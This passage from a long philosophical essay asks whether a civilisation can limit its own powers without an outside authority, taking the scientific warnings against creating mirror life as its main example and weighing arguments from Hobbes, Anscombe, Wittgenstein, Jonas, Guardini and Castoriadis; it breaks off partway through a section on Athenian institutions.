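# Whether a civilisation can restrain its own powers without an outside authority to judge it

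## What the question asks and what an outside authority would do

Self-limitation is a collective's decision not to use or develop a power that it has or could have. Companies and states limit themselves fairly often, though usually where a court, a regulator or a stronger neighbour could intervene. It is harder to say whether a whole civilisation could do so. It would have to recognise that it is not competent to handle one of its powers, and then hold back, with nobody outside it to confirm that judgement or enforce the decision. The problem falls within the philosophy of groups, political theory and the history of dangerous technologies.

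Biologists have recently encountered an unusually clear example in mirror life, a hypothetical kind of organism whose molecules are mirror images of those found in nature. Many biological molecules could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, as gloves do, but life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed nucleotides in its DNA. Enzymes and immune receptors work by shape, so they often fail to recognise a molecule of the opposite hand, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The body is therefore slow to break down single mirror molecules, which makes them attractive as drugs. For the same reason, a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance.

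In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded three million dollars to biologists who wanted to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", as Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* recounts. In December 2024 recipients of that grant joined a group of 38 researchers who warned against the whole project, in *Science* and in a 299-page technical report. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported that the ability to build such cells was probably a decade or more away. Nobody has a mirror bacterium to test, so the group argued from known biology and existing experiments. They granted that such an organism would start with fewer nutrients it could use. They may be wrong, but no older civilisation has left a record of how the experiment went, and no outside authority with a better understanding than biologists have exists to check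 their reasoning.

### Whether humanity is the kind of thing that can hold back

In February 2025, at a conference at Asilomar in California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal against creating mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Signatories writing in Think Global Health treat this as a rare instance of global cooperation. But the appeal does not bind other biologists or governments, which leaves open who is supposed to refrain.

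A collective agent is a group organised well enough to form judgements and act on them as one. The usual starting point is *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. Their test, which appears in *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), requires an agent to have beliefs about how things are, have desires or preferences about how they should be, and act on the two together. Companies, trade unions, governments and churches pass. In *Five elements of group agency* (2025), Pettit added that a group agent acts through an authorised spokesperson or a constructed voice, and so becomes able to make and honour commitments. This matters for self-limitation because a group that limits itself is making a commitment about what it will do later, when the forbidden thing may be easier and more tempting.

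Humanity does badly on these tests. It has no procedure for combining the beliefs of eight billion people into one judgement, and no office that can make promises on their behalf. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, the philosopher Bill Wringe reviews the leading accounts of group agency and finds that most of them exclude the world's population. Peter French's account requires a corporate decision structure and Margaret Gilbert's requires a readiness for joint action, and the world as a whole seems to have neither.

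Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on threats to humanity's survival, concedes in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* (2020) that humanity "is not a coherent agent". He thinks this matters little, because all collective agents have internal conflicts and people still talk sensibly about a company's interests or a country's priorities. This seems too quick. A company whose directors loathe each other can still settle what it does by a board vote, but humanity has no such vote.

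Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, treats this as a matter of degree. An autonomous agent controls its actions through rational reflection. In *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, Sandberg (2025) calls humanity's present capacity to do this questionable, because its institutions reflect well enough but have too little influence over what states then do. However, he sees signs that humanity may be slowly acquiring an agency it does not yet have, citing the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

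If humanity is not an agent, the question may have a trivial answer, which is that a civilisation cannot restrain itself because there is nobody to do the restraining. Wringe argues that groups that are not agents can become agents, as when individuals found a corporation. The individuals do the founding, so it does not presuppose the agent it creates. Until the group is organised, it can still have a duty, but the demand is addressed to its members. His example is Germany in 1945. One might think that the German people had a duty to hold the Nazi leadership to account in law, though no German state existed that could do so and no private citizen could do it alone. Each citizen could, however, owe a contribution to building a state with working courts. On this view, "humanity should not make mirror life" is a meaningful demand, and it requires a biologist or a minister to help set up whatever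 could meet it. Wringe (2025), in *What Can We Do?*, has since argued that people can fittingly feel a collective regret over harms that no existing agent could have prevented, provided that they could have formed an agent able to prevent them.

### Civilisational virtues and the missing guardian

Ord approaches the question mainly through the idea of civilisational virtues and vices. In a passage of his book that Sandberg quotes, he proposes looking past the morality of individual acts to the dispositions and character of humanity as a whole, and asking how these help or hurt its chances of flourishing. Prudence, patience and self-discipline would be virtues at that scale. Ord leaves open whether civilisational virtues have moral weight of their own or are only useful for diagnosing weaknesses.

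A civilisation's virtue need not be the sum of its members' virtues. The routines of science can correct for individual scientists' biases, and a society of patient people may still use up its resources if nothing coordinates them. On most accounts, good results are not enough for virtue, because they can come about for the wrong reasons. Sandberg's example is a world at peace only because everyone fears annihilation. Two of the virtues on his list bear directly on self-limitation. A truthful civilisation keeps its model of itself accurate, and an intellectually humble one recognises that it is fallible and avoids overconfident action. A civilisation with both would be well placed to notice when it could not handle something, but it might not be able to tell that it had them, since an overconfident civilisation would presumably also rate itself as humble.

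In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) writes that humanity's power has grown until it can destroy itself, while its wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all". He compares humanity to an adolescent. A typical species lasts about a million years and humanity is some 200,000 years old, which would make it about sixteen in a human life of eighty. Like a sixteen-year-old, it is rapidly getting stronger and is careless about long-term costs. Societies steer the young away from dangers they do not yet understand and grant them freedoms gradually. Ord observes that humanity has no "caring guardian" to do the same for it.

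The comparison with adolescence is useful mostly for where it fails. Adolescents mature on a fairly reliable schedule, among adults who have already done so, and everyone knows roughly what a mature person is like. None of this is true of a species. We can't infer from the average lifespan of mammal and mollusc species when a civilisation will become prudent, or whether it ever will. Wringe also uses an example about children, in which the demand that small children be quiet in a theatre is addressed to their parents. If no parents are present, the demand has to be addressed to the children themselves.

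### Setting the standard, judging, enforcing

An outside authority is anyone or anything outside the collective that could set a standard for it, judge whether the collective meets that standard, or enforce the verdict. A collective may need outside help with one of these jobs and manage the others by itself.

For mirror life, setting the standard means deciding how much risk is too much and who carries the burden of proof. The Asilomar signatories did this themselves. Their wording puts the burden on anyone who wants to go ahead, but it doesn't define "severe" or "convincingly", and people with a stake in the answer will define them. An outside authority could define those terms without regard to anyone's career or national advantage.

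Judging means deciding whether the evidence meets the standard, and only biologists have the knowledge to do it. Several of the 38 had long regarded mirror organisms as a scientific goal but had abandoned it by 2024 because of their own analysis, so people inside a field can evidently rule against their own projects. Yet in 2019 the same field, with a national funder behind it, had thought safe deployment was a reasonable aim. At least one of those two judgements was badly wrong, and the correction came from much the same people who had made the first one. An optimist could take this as evidence that the method worked, while a pessimist might wonder which other projects have dangers that their fields have not yet recognised.

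The signatories themselves are least confident about enforcement. In Think Global Health, they concede that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" and that, once the technology became feasible, it is hard to see how anyone could stop a determined bad actor. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but its recommendation is not binding. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, said in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* that he was disappointed that no moratorium had followed at once. Enforcement is also getting harder. The United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026, as quoted by BBC Science Focus, that the ability to develop mirror life is growing and that falling costs could allow a wider range of actors to try.

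"Outside" is relative to a group. A national government is outside the profession of synthetic biology and can set rules for it, inspect its laboratories and close them. The UNESCO committee is outside any one government. Neither is outside humanity, so if all humans share the flaw, moving the decision up a level does not remove it.

### Not knowing and not being able to stop

A civilisation may rush into a danger because it does not know its limits, or because it knows them but cannot stop while its rivals continue. The two failures look alike in their results but need different remedies. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of a strategy by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, lists reasons why someone might create mirror life despite the danger. Some actors may reject the scientists' concerns or believe that they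 can control the risk; these people do not know their limits. Others may want a weapon. The RAND researchers also warn that a strategy confined to America's allies could provoke the competition it was meant to avoid. A state in such a race might accept the warning about mirror life and create it anyway.

Inspectors and treaties help a state that would gladly stop if it could be sure the others had stopped too. They don't help when everyone has made the same mistake, because the world could then pass every inspection and still end in disaster. Better judgement is little use to a government that already judges correctly but feels trapped. Writers disagree about which failure is deeper. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, by the independent researcher Wei Dai (2026), lists among other flaws that humans do not realise how incompetent they are at philosophy and long-range strategy. One commenter replied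 that the real bottleneck is large-scale coordination, which Dai had mentioned only in a parenthesis.

So far, mirror life looks like a problem of knowledge rather than competition. The signatories writing in Think Global Health know of no scientist who still has the long-term goal of making it, so there is no race. The summary of the RAND report mentions laboratories that have stated the goal of making a viable mirror cell, though these may include the ones that have since renounced it. A race could start quickly if one government came to suspect another of pursuing mirror life.

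### Candidates for the post

Thinkers have looked for an outside authority in some very different places.

- God, on a believer's account, could do all three jobs without error, but human beings would still have to agree on what God requires.
- Rival societies are quick to judge one another and sometimes able to enforce the verdict, though they have an interest in the outcome, and a single global civilisation has no rivals unless it meets some from elsewhere.
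- Natural or cultural selection removes groups whose rules serve them badly, which is a verdict of a sort, but one that comes too late for the group concerned and needs many groups to work on.
- A world government, such as the "singleton" of the philosopher Nick Bostrom (a world order with one decision-making agency at the top), could enforce a limit on everyone, yet it would consist of the same fallible people and might, as Sandberg notes, be profoundly unvirtuous.
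- Later generations will judge the present with the benefit of hindsight, but they cannot stop it from doing anything, and they exist only if it has not gone too badly wrong.
- The facts themselves settle whether a mirror bacterium would spread, though not how much risk is acceptable, and people might learn the answer only by making one.

### Errors a civilisation can come back from

How badly a civilisation needs any of these depends on the consequences of its mistakes. An error is recoverable if it leaves the collective able to notice and correct it. Extinction removes both abilities. A society may also survive an error that it cannot recover from, such as handing all power to people who suppress criticism, which destroys its means of noticing the error.

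John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked on the atomic bomb, thought in 1955 that there could be no general cure for the dangers of technology, only "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" (quoted in Nielsen 2024, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*). That is sound advice when a wrong decision can be followed by a right one. Mirror life may not allow this, because the RAND researchers think containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment, which would rule out learning by trial and error. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, worries about a wider class of dangers he calls "recipes for ruin", which are simple and cheap procedures that a small group could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity. None is known today. He expects that someone will eventually find one under present institutions, though he offers this as an opinion and doesn't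 argue it in detail.

Holding back can be an error too. If the 38 are mistaken, a halt would mean losing some knowledge and perhaps some medicines, since mirror organisms might have made mirror molecules cheaply. But the Asilomar wording allows for new evidence, and people can lift a needless halt, whereas they cannot recall a bacterium that has spread through the soil. This asymmetry is a good argument for caution about mirror life in particular. The argument weakens when the enforcement is also hard to undo, and a world authority strong enough to police every laboratory might be very hard to dismantle.

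### Where the positions part

On one view, a civilisation cannot judge itself, because it would have to use its own judgement to assess that judgement. The opposing view is that societies can limit themselves without a higher authority, by making their decisions hard to reverse later and by letting their members hold one another to them. A third group proposes delay. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill propose a Long Reflection, in which humanity, once safe, works out its values before making irreversible choices. Dai proposes a Long Self-Correction, in which humanity fixes its flaws before building extremely powerful technology. Others rely on institutions, and would either divide power so that no part can act unchecked or concentrate it in a world authority.

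They disagree about whether a collective can, as a matter of logic, consistently believe that it is incompetent, when that belief is itself a product of the competence in doubt. They also disagree about how much a group can learn about its own abilities from the inside, and about whether auditors from outside an organisation, but still inside the society, can judge those abilities any better. Finally, they interpret the history of earlier limits on dangerous technology differently. Mirror life doesn't yet provide evidence on this last dispute, because the scientists' warning dates only from December 2024 and nobody has had the chance to ignore it, since nobody can make a mirror cell.

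## The case that a civilisation cannot be its own judge

People tend to favour themselves, so courts do not let them judge their own cases and find another judge instead. Some philosophers worry that a civilisation judging itself faces a deeper problem, which even complete honesty would not solve. Some argue that nobody can really bind himself, others that a verdict nobody else could correct is not a verdict, and others that people give up great powers only under a law they did not make.

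### Whether anyone can bind himself

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign, the highest authority in a state, is not subject to the state's own laws. A sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, so he was free of it all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* reprints the passage, which ends "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". Hobbes applied this to "an assembly, or one man", so he had collectives in mind as well as individuals. Jean-Jacques Rousseau later agreed about collectives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*, he held that a citizen can owe duties to the sovereign people, because he is only a part of it, but that the people as a whole cannot owe obligations to itself.

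In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, the British philosopher Anscombe (1958) objected to Immanuel Kant's idea of making laws for oneself. She wrote that one might as well call each of a man's decisions a vote, with a majority that is always one to nothing. She argued that legislation "requires superior power in the legislator", and that a verdict needs a law and a judge. In her view, people who believe in neither may still feel the force of the word "verdict" but no longer mean anything by it. She compared them to people who still call things "criminal" after they have abolished and forgotten the criminal courts.

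Applied to a civilisation, the argument runs as follows.

1. A limit binds a collective only if the collective cannot lift it whenever it likes.
2. Whoever imposes a limit on himself can lift it whenever he likes, unless someone with superior power prevents him.
3. Nobody has superior power over a whole civilisation.
4. Therefore no limit that a civilisation imposes on itself binds it.

If everyone behind the Asilomar appeal decided next year that research had shown mirror life to be safe, or stopped caring, nobody would have the authority to tell them that the limit still applied.

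The best answers to Hobbes come from a debate about individuals. In 1959 the American philosopher Marcus Singer used similar reasoning to deny that people have duties to themselves. If I owe you five dollars, you can cancel the debt, so if I owed myself five dollars, I could cancel it myself. Singer thought that a duty I could cancel myself was no duty. Daniel Muñoz rejects that last claim in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020). He borrows the philosopher G. A. Cohen's point against Hobbes that a sovereign who can repeal a law is still subject to it until he does. In the same way, a student who can drop a class at any time still has to attend until she drops it.

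Muñoz also checks whether Hobbes's maxim might be a truth of logic. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, the maxim would be ◊◊p → ◊p, where the diamond means "it is permissible that". In words, if one may make something permissible, it is already permissible. His counterexample is a law that bans birthday cakes but lets people petition for an exception. A man who petitions may then bake, but if he never petitions, baking remains illegal for him, although he could have made it legal. So the premise that a limit binds only those who cannot lift it is false, at least as a point of logic.

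Muñoz himself accepts that this achieves less than it seems to. Suppose the sovereign's law forbids littering. The law gives him a reason not to litter while it stands, but he can satisfy that reason by changing the law and then littering. Muñoz concludes that a duty one can easily waive gives one no reason to comply with it. He relies on a principle he calls Stability, which says that the force of a reason against doing something cannot depend on one's not doing it. On this view, a civilisation's ban on mirror life would give it no reason to avoid making mirror life, only a reason to repeal the ban first. The danger of the bacteria would still be a reason not to make them, but the ban would add nothing to it, so self-limitation would be of little use.

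Janis David Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, thinks Muñoz concedes too much. His example is a painter, Francis, who destroys his masterpiece because his brother sneers at it, and afterwards blames himself. The blame makes sense only if Francis had a decisive reason not to destroy the painting. If destroying it also released him from his duty to himself, so that the duty never gave him a reason not to, it is hard to see what he blames himself for.

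Schaab also replies that people cannot release themselves from duties to themselves as easily as Muñoz supposes. He cites Yuliya Kanygina, who holds that a release counts only if the person endorses it on reflection. A medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado has not released himself from the duty not to harm himself, but a leading scientist who weighs the risk against a possible breakthrough has. On Schaab's own account, a person owes some duties to himself in a particular role. A philosopher who owes it to himself as a philosopher to finish a paper can't release himself because he wants to play video games, since that wish isn't part of being a philosopher. Paul Schofield, a critic of this view, compares someone with a duty he can waive to a prisoner who holds the keys to her own handcuffs. Schaab answers that such a prisoner is still under some restraint,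 and that releasing oneself is hard in practice.

This answer arguably suits collectives better than individuals. Only his own conscience stops a man from dropping a resolution, but a collective can require in advance a large majority, a public hearing or a delay before it lifts a limit. Lifting a limit also differs from breaking it. Muñoz describes a man who has promised a friend a lift from the airport and knows that she would gladly release him from the promise. Schaab points out that the man's duty ends only if he asks. If he simply fails to turn up, he has wronged her. Similarly, a government that repealed its ban in public would have done something different from one that secretly built a mirror cell, even if nobody could have stopped the repeal.

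### A limit that outlives the people who set it

Francis is the same man before and after he destroys the painting, but a civilisation replaces all its members in little more than a century, so a limit set by one generation may not be self-imposed for the next. People born in 2080 will have had no part in what was agreed at Asilomar. Anscombe notes that nobody can enter a contract without knowing it, so we can't easily say that they agreed by being born. If the old limit does bind them, it looks more like rule by earlier generations than self-limitation.

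One response is that each generation owes its restraint to later ones. Schofield makes a similar argument about individuals: a young smoker owes it to his older self not to ruin his lungs, and he cannot release himself now because only the older self could do so. A civilisation is in much the same position, since it cannot ask the unborn for permission. Muñoz and Schaab think this account gives the wrong answers about a single life. It seems to forbid a painful operation next month that would prevent years of worse pain, because the self who will suffer the operation has not consented. This objection is much weaker between generations, because those who bear the burden and those who benefit are different people, and it is reasonable to ask whether one may burden the first for the sake of the second.

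Another of Schaab's objections, a version of Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, is more serious for a civilisation than for a person. A choice about a powerful technology affects which people meet and have children, and so who will exist. Those born after a reckless choice usually can't complain that it made them worse off, because without it they would not have been born. If the choice ends in extinction, there will be no later people to wrong.

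Duties between people who are alive at the same time avoid most of these difficulties. A civilisation never replaces all its members at once. A biologist who might make a mirror bacterium today owes it to everyone else alive not to endanger them, and she cannot waive their claims because those claims belong to them. Anscombe's joke about a majority of one to nothing does not apply here either, since a large group can outvote and overpower any one of its members. Rousseau's distinction allows for all of this, but not for a duty that would still hold if everybody wanted to be rid of it. Total agreement is unlikely among eight billion people, some of whom are infants and can't agree to anything, but a large majority that has changed its mind could have much the same effect.

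So Hobbes does not establish that self-imposed limits are impossible. Their strength depends on how difficult the procedure for lifting them is and how willing members are to press their claims on each other. However, Kanygina's test requires someone to distinguish a considered decision to lift a limit from an act of bravado. When a whole civilisation wants to lift a limit, the same people who want to lift it must judge whether they have thought hard enough.

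### When whatever seems right is right

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain private sensation. The man has no definition that anyone else could use, and can check the sensation only against his memory of earlier ones. When he next writes "S", he may feel sure that the sensation is the same, but nothing separates his being right from his feeling sure. Wittgenstein concludes in section 258 that whatever seems right to the man will be right, which only means that we can't talk about "right" here. In section 265 he describes someone who checks his memory of a train's departure time by picturing a page of the timetable. If he can't test the picture either, he is like a reader who buys several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

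On a common reading, other people solve the diarist's problem. A child who calls a lemon "orange" makes a mistake because the adults around her can correct her. In *Wittgenstein on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1980), the British philosopher Crispin Wright asked whether a whole community could be mistaken in this way. He concluded that it has no standard to meet, because there is no authority above it. Wright was writing about the rules of language and mathematics, but a pessimist can extend his conclusion to a civilisation's opinion of itself.

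1. A judgement can be right only if it could have seemed right and been wrong.
2. A judgement can seem right and be wrong only where somebody else could correct it.
3. Nobody outside a whole civilisation could correct its judgements.
4. Therefore, when a whole civilisation judges that it is competent to handle a power, its judgement cannot be right.

If this argument is sound, more committees will not help. A second panel of biologists who learned from the same textbooks as the first could not independently check the first panel's judgment.

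The argument's weak point is its claim that only other people can make the difference between seeming right and being right. In the 1840s most physicians blamed cholera on bad air. Even if everyone had agreed with them, people who drank from contaminated wells would still have died. Wright's defenders can reply that a community also settles what counts as "safe" in a new case by how it goes on using the word. That may be true, but how the community uses the word doesn't change how many people die.

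Anscombe describes a kind of fact that fits this reply well. A plant needs a certain environment in the sense that it won't flourish without it, and this is true whether or not anyone cares about the plant. She had little respect for agreement as a source of standards, because she thought nobody could be impressed by the "norms" of a society after reflecting on what such norms can be like. But she does approve of someone who follows the best rules he can frame until he learns something better, and who suspects that he may be "hopelessly wrong in some essential way". A whole society can sensibly have the same suspicion, provided that there is something for it to be wrong about.

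The argument also rules out unfavourable verdicts, which is a further difficulty for the pessimist. If a civilisation cannot rightly judge its own competence, nobody inside it can rightly say that it is incompetent or that it overestimates itself. Anyone who thinks humanity really is unfit to handle some technology already believes there is a fact about its fitness.

### Whether competence is a fact

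To say that a civilisation is competent to handle a power is to predict that, if it had the power, it would avoid certain outcomes for a certain time with a certain probability, and to judge that this is good enough. A driving test combines the same two things. Whether a learner would stop in time if a child ran into the road is a fact about her, the road and the car, but the licensing authority decides how short a stopping distance she needs in order to pass.

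The prediction may be very hard to make, but its truth doesn't depend on agreement. Biologists changed their minds about mirror cells between 2019 and 2024, while the chemistry of mirror bacteria stayed the same. Whichever judgement was wrong was wrong about the bacteria, regardless of how many biologists shared it.

Setting the standard is a harder problem, because no outside authority exists to do it and the civilisation will have to set its own. This matters less in extreme cases, since a civilisation that kills all its members has failed to handle its powers on any plausible account. It matters more for a technology that would leave people alive and comfortable but unable to govern themselves, because some of them would call that a success. A civilisation could then adjust the standard little by little until it met it, and Wittgenstein's worry that whatever seems right will count as right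 would apply almost exactly.

The case of mirror bacteria suggests that a fact may hold whether or not people agree on it and still be impossible to check in time. The reply to Wright therefore establishes what "competent" means, but it helps in practice only where people can recover from the error or where a small test can stand in for the real thing.

### Power over one's own power

Romano Guardini, a German Catholic priest and philosopher, argued in *The End of the Modern World* (1950) that modern man has power over things but not yet power over his own power. He thought people had gained enormous means without the character to govern their use, a lack that more information would not fix, and that they tended to assume any increase in power was progress. According to *The question of technology as power in Romano Guardini*, he thought an order for power could come only from human beings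 themselves. People substitute formal arrangements for this order, but "organisation alone does not create morality". That leaves the prior question of whether human beings can master their own powers.

The Catholic Church has taken up this diagnosis. Pope Francis quoted Guardini's remark that "contemporary man has not been trained to use power well" in his 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'*, and Leo XIV (2026) quotes it again in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical largely about artificial intelligence. Leo writes that new technologies such as artificial intelligence and biotechnology require a new spiritual, ethical and political framework because they are so powerful. At the encyclical's Vatican launch in May 2026, the theologian Anna Rowlands (2026) called Guardini's remark a "spiritual diagnosis" and asked who determines the image of human worth that people encounter in these technologies.

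Hans Jonas, a German-born Jewish philosopher, wondered in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) whether an ethics could restrain the extreme powers people now have without the category of the sacred, which the scientific enlightenment had done most to destroy. Fear can restrain people when a danger is close, but it works badly when the danger is distant and uncertain and the first steps look harmless. People who hold something sacred, by contrast, do not weigh it against the benefits of violating it. Anscombe similarly argues that the absolute prohibitions of Jewish and Christian ethics, such as the one on killing the innocent, are strict so that nobody will be "tempted by fear or hope of consequences". She could find no leading English academic moralist since Henry Sidgwick, in the nineteenth century, whose theory left room for such prohibitions.

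None of these writers sets out the following argument in full, but it combines their concerns.

1. A civilisation will reliably hold back from a power that it badly wants only if its members treat some uses of that power as forbidden whatever the benefits.
2. People who believe that they made a prohibition themselves will sooner or later weigh it against the benefits.
3. Therefore a civilisation will reliably hold back only if its members believe in a law that they did not make.
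4. A civilisation that recognises nothing sacred believes in no such law.
5. Therefore it will not reliably hold back.

Jonas himself attempted the best reply. He thought that faith could not be produced on demand but that people needed ethics with or without it, so he tried to derive a prohibition from nature. Living things have purposes, even if only survival, and Jonas held that a world with purposes in it is better than one without. Human beings can also take responsibility for other things that have purposes, so he concluded that their first duty is to ensure that beings capable of responsibility go on existing. His model was a newborn baby, whose helplessness, he thought, obliges anyone who can help to do so, even without a contract or a commandment. From this he derived a rule that nobody may risk the existence of humanity as a whole, whatever the possible gain. He also advised giving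 more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones when the stakes are so high. The rule would serve the same purpose as a sacred veto without requiring belief in God.

The doubtful step is from the fact that organisms have purposes to the claim that it is good that they do. A bacterium that kills its host has purposes in Jonas's sense, but it is not obviously good that it does. Anscombe's account of need suggests a more modest argument. If humanity will not survive unless it avoids certain gambles, then it needs to avoid them, and this is true without anyone having legislated it. She adds that a need affects what people do only if they want whatever has the need to flourish. But she also thinks that nobody could go through life without ever wanting anything he judged he needed. So a civilisation that recognised its need for a limit would have some motive to keep to it. That motive may still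 be too weak, as Jonas thought fear of distant consequences was.

The premise that people come to bargain with their own prohibitions is psychological, and there is evidence on both sides. Many people without religious belief will not consider torturing a child for any reward, and do not seem to need a lawgiver to keep them from reconsidering. Believers have often found exceptions to commandments they thought divine. The Greek-French philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis thought that a society limits itself properly only when it knows that it made its own laws. A safer claim is that belief in a law that people did not make is one way to keep a prohibition from being negotiated, and that secular substitutes have less of a track record when the prize is very large.

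Some religious writers would reject even this. The Distributist Review's *The Power of Humility in the Technocratic Age*, a theological reading of Guardini, argues that people evade the problem unless they trace it to their alienation from a personal God. That may be true if the aim is to heal the human heart, but a civilisation that only needs to avoid making one kind of bacterium could perhaps do so without that diagnosis.

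The Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn accepted that the moral law comes from outside, but still thought that nations could limit themselves. In his 1974 essay "Repentance and Self-Limitation in the Life of Nations", he applied moral terms usually kept for individuals to whole nations. He argued that a nation should repent of the harm it has done and then restrain itself. He wanted Russia to give up its ambitions abroad and develop its own north-east. He observed that others had sometimes curbed the greed of a minority, with much bloodshed, but that only the majority could curb its own. He mostly urges nations to restrain themselves, which is weak evidence that they will. But the essay does show that someone can believe in a higher law without waiting for a higher power to enforce it.

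Leo XIV believes in an authority above humanity, but he expects communities and governments to slow the adoption of artificial intelligence. OSV News' *'Magnifica Humanitas'* reports that he defends a slower pace and calls for political involvement capable of "slowing things down when everything is accelerating". He also warns that a "more moral AI" is not enough if only a few people determine its morality.

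### Which job needs an outsider

Hobbes's argument is about enforcement. It is strongest where nearly everyone wants to lift a limit and weakest where members still have claims against each other. Anscombe's claim about superior power concerns who may set the standard, though her remarks on verdicts also apply to judging. If she is right, the rules a civilisation makes for itself are not laws, but they may still be good, and the civilisation may still need them.

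The argument from Wittgenstein and Wright concerns how a civilisation judges itself. It fails where the facts would show the civilisation to be wrong, but keeps some force where the civilisation also sets the standard it must meet. Guardini and Jonas are mainly concerned with where the standard comes from and whether people will respect it when nobody enforces it. A law from God would answer the first question. Solzhenitsyn hoped Russia would accept such a law, but a nation that did would still have to decide for itself whether a particular laboratory had broken it, and then close the laboratory if it had.

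## The case that a society can limit itself with no authority above it

Castoriadis agreed that nothing stands above a society, but he thought a society could still limit itself. In his view, no society has ever had an outside authority, but many have believed they had one, and this belief kept them from questioning their own laws.

### Societies that know they made their laws

In *Democracy as Procedure and Democracy as Regime*, Castoriadis argued that every society creates its own institutions, and with them its ideas of what is worth living and dying for. Most societies attribute these creations to someone or something else, such as ancestors, gods, or the laws of history or the market. He called these societies heteronomous, from the Greek words for "other" and "law". Their members can ask only questions that their shared beliefs already answer. An autonomous society knows that it made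 its laws, so it can ask whether they are good. Castoriadis thought this had happened only twice, and only partially, in ancient Greece and in western Europe since the end of the Middle Ages. Padilla calls this claim extremely controversial in *A Theory of Tragedy in Cornelius Castoriadis*.

People who stop appealing to gods or ancestors have to give one another reasons. The Greeks called this *logon didonai*, giving an account, and Castoriadis thought that in an autonomous society everyone must account for what they say and do. This obligation partly replaces an outside judge, because people with power have to answer to their equals.

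Public Seminar's *Self Limitation and Democracy* (2018) describes autonomy as a condition in which society recognises no external limits on its power to make institutions. In a passage that Padilla quotes from *The Greek Polis and the Creation of Democracy* (1983), Castoriadis concluded that people in a democracy can do anything and "must know that they ought not to do just anything". He therefore called democracy the regime of self-limitation, and also a regime of historical risk.

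The risk Castoriadis had in mind was hubris, which in Greek meant excessive pride and was also the name of a crime. He used the word more narrowly. Unlike a thief, who breaks a rule set by others, someone guilty of hubris crosses a limit that nobody had set, when only self-restraint could have stopped him. New technologies often put people in such situations. No law forbade mirror cells in 2019, when biologists accepted money to make them.

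Humphrey (2008), in *Democracy and the Moral Imperative to Philosophize*, notices an awkward case for this view. Castoriadis admired Socrates as a citizen who questioned his city's beliefs, but in Plato's *Apology* Socrates says that a god gave him the task. Belief in an authority above Athens evidently did not stop Socrates from questioning the city, and may have given him the courage to do so. Castoriadis could reply that the danger lies in using a god to end debate, and that Socrates cited his god as a reason to question people.

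### Finding a standard without going outside

If a society makes its own standards, it is not obvious how it could fail them. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel faced a similar difficulty about knowledge in the introduction to his *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). To test whether we know what we think we know, we seem to need a criterion, but anyone who doubts our knowledge can doubt our criterion too. Hegel answered that a way of thinking supplies the criterion by which it fails. Anyone who claims to know something distinguishes between the thing as he takes it to be and the thing as it is in itself. He draws both sides of this distinction himself, so he can compare them without outside help, and he sometimes finds that they do not match. When he revises his view, his idea of what he was trying to know changes too, so he will judge the new view by a new criterion.

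The French Revolution provides a political example. In August 1789 the National Assembly declared that men are born and remain free and equal in rights, but the revolutionaries did not let women vote. In 1791 the playwright Olympe de Gouges published a declaration of the rights of woman modelled on theirs, comparing what they did with the principle they already professed. French courts held women responsible for their crimes, so the revolutionaries could not easily answer that women were not responsible persons and so fell outside the principle. De Gouges wrote that since a woman has the right to mount the scaffold, she must also have the right to mount the speaker's platform. To be consistent, the revolutionaries had to stop punishing women, abandon equal rights or admit women to politics. France eventually admitted them, which changed the principle as well as the practice, because "men"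 now had to mean human beings.

The revolutionaries guillotined de Gouges in 1793, and French women did not vote until 1945. Her argument was as good in 1791 as it was later, but she could not make anyone act on it. Biologists had undertaken to deploy mirror cells "safely", and they turned against the cells much more quickly, without needing anyone to give them a new value.

This kind of criticism needs a standard the society already professes. Nobody could embarrass a society that openly valued conquest by pointing to its conquests. It also needs critics, and Castoriadis did not think every society could produce them. In a passage published by Chto Delat, a Russian collective of artists and writers, he argued that a society must already have changed before anyone in it can say "Our laws are unjust, our gods are false". Otherwise the critic has no idea of freedom or truth to appeal to.

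Jürgen Habermas, another German philosopher, made a related claim about the modern age in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985). He argued that modern people no longer take their standards from an earlier period, so modernity "has to create its normativity out of itself". But he thought a norm was valid only if everyone it affected could accept it in a free and open argument, so creating a norm was not enough to make it valid. In the same book, he criticised Castoriadis for blurring the difference between what a society finds meaningful and what is valid.

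That complaint matters a good deal for dangerous technologies. A society could sincerely create the norm that it may take any gamble it likes. Castoriadis can say that its members would still owe one another reasons, but this doesn't settle which reasons are good. Habermas's test is stricter, since the people who would bear the risk could reject the norm. But the unborn cannot take part in the discussion, so the living would have to guess what they would say.

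### How the Athenians appealed against themselves

Castoriadis did not expect good arguments alone to make a society limit itself. According to Padilla, he named three legal procedures and tragedy as Athenian institutions of self-limitation in his Paris seminars.

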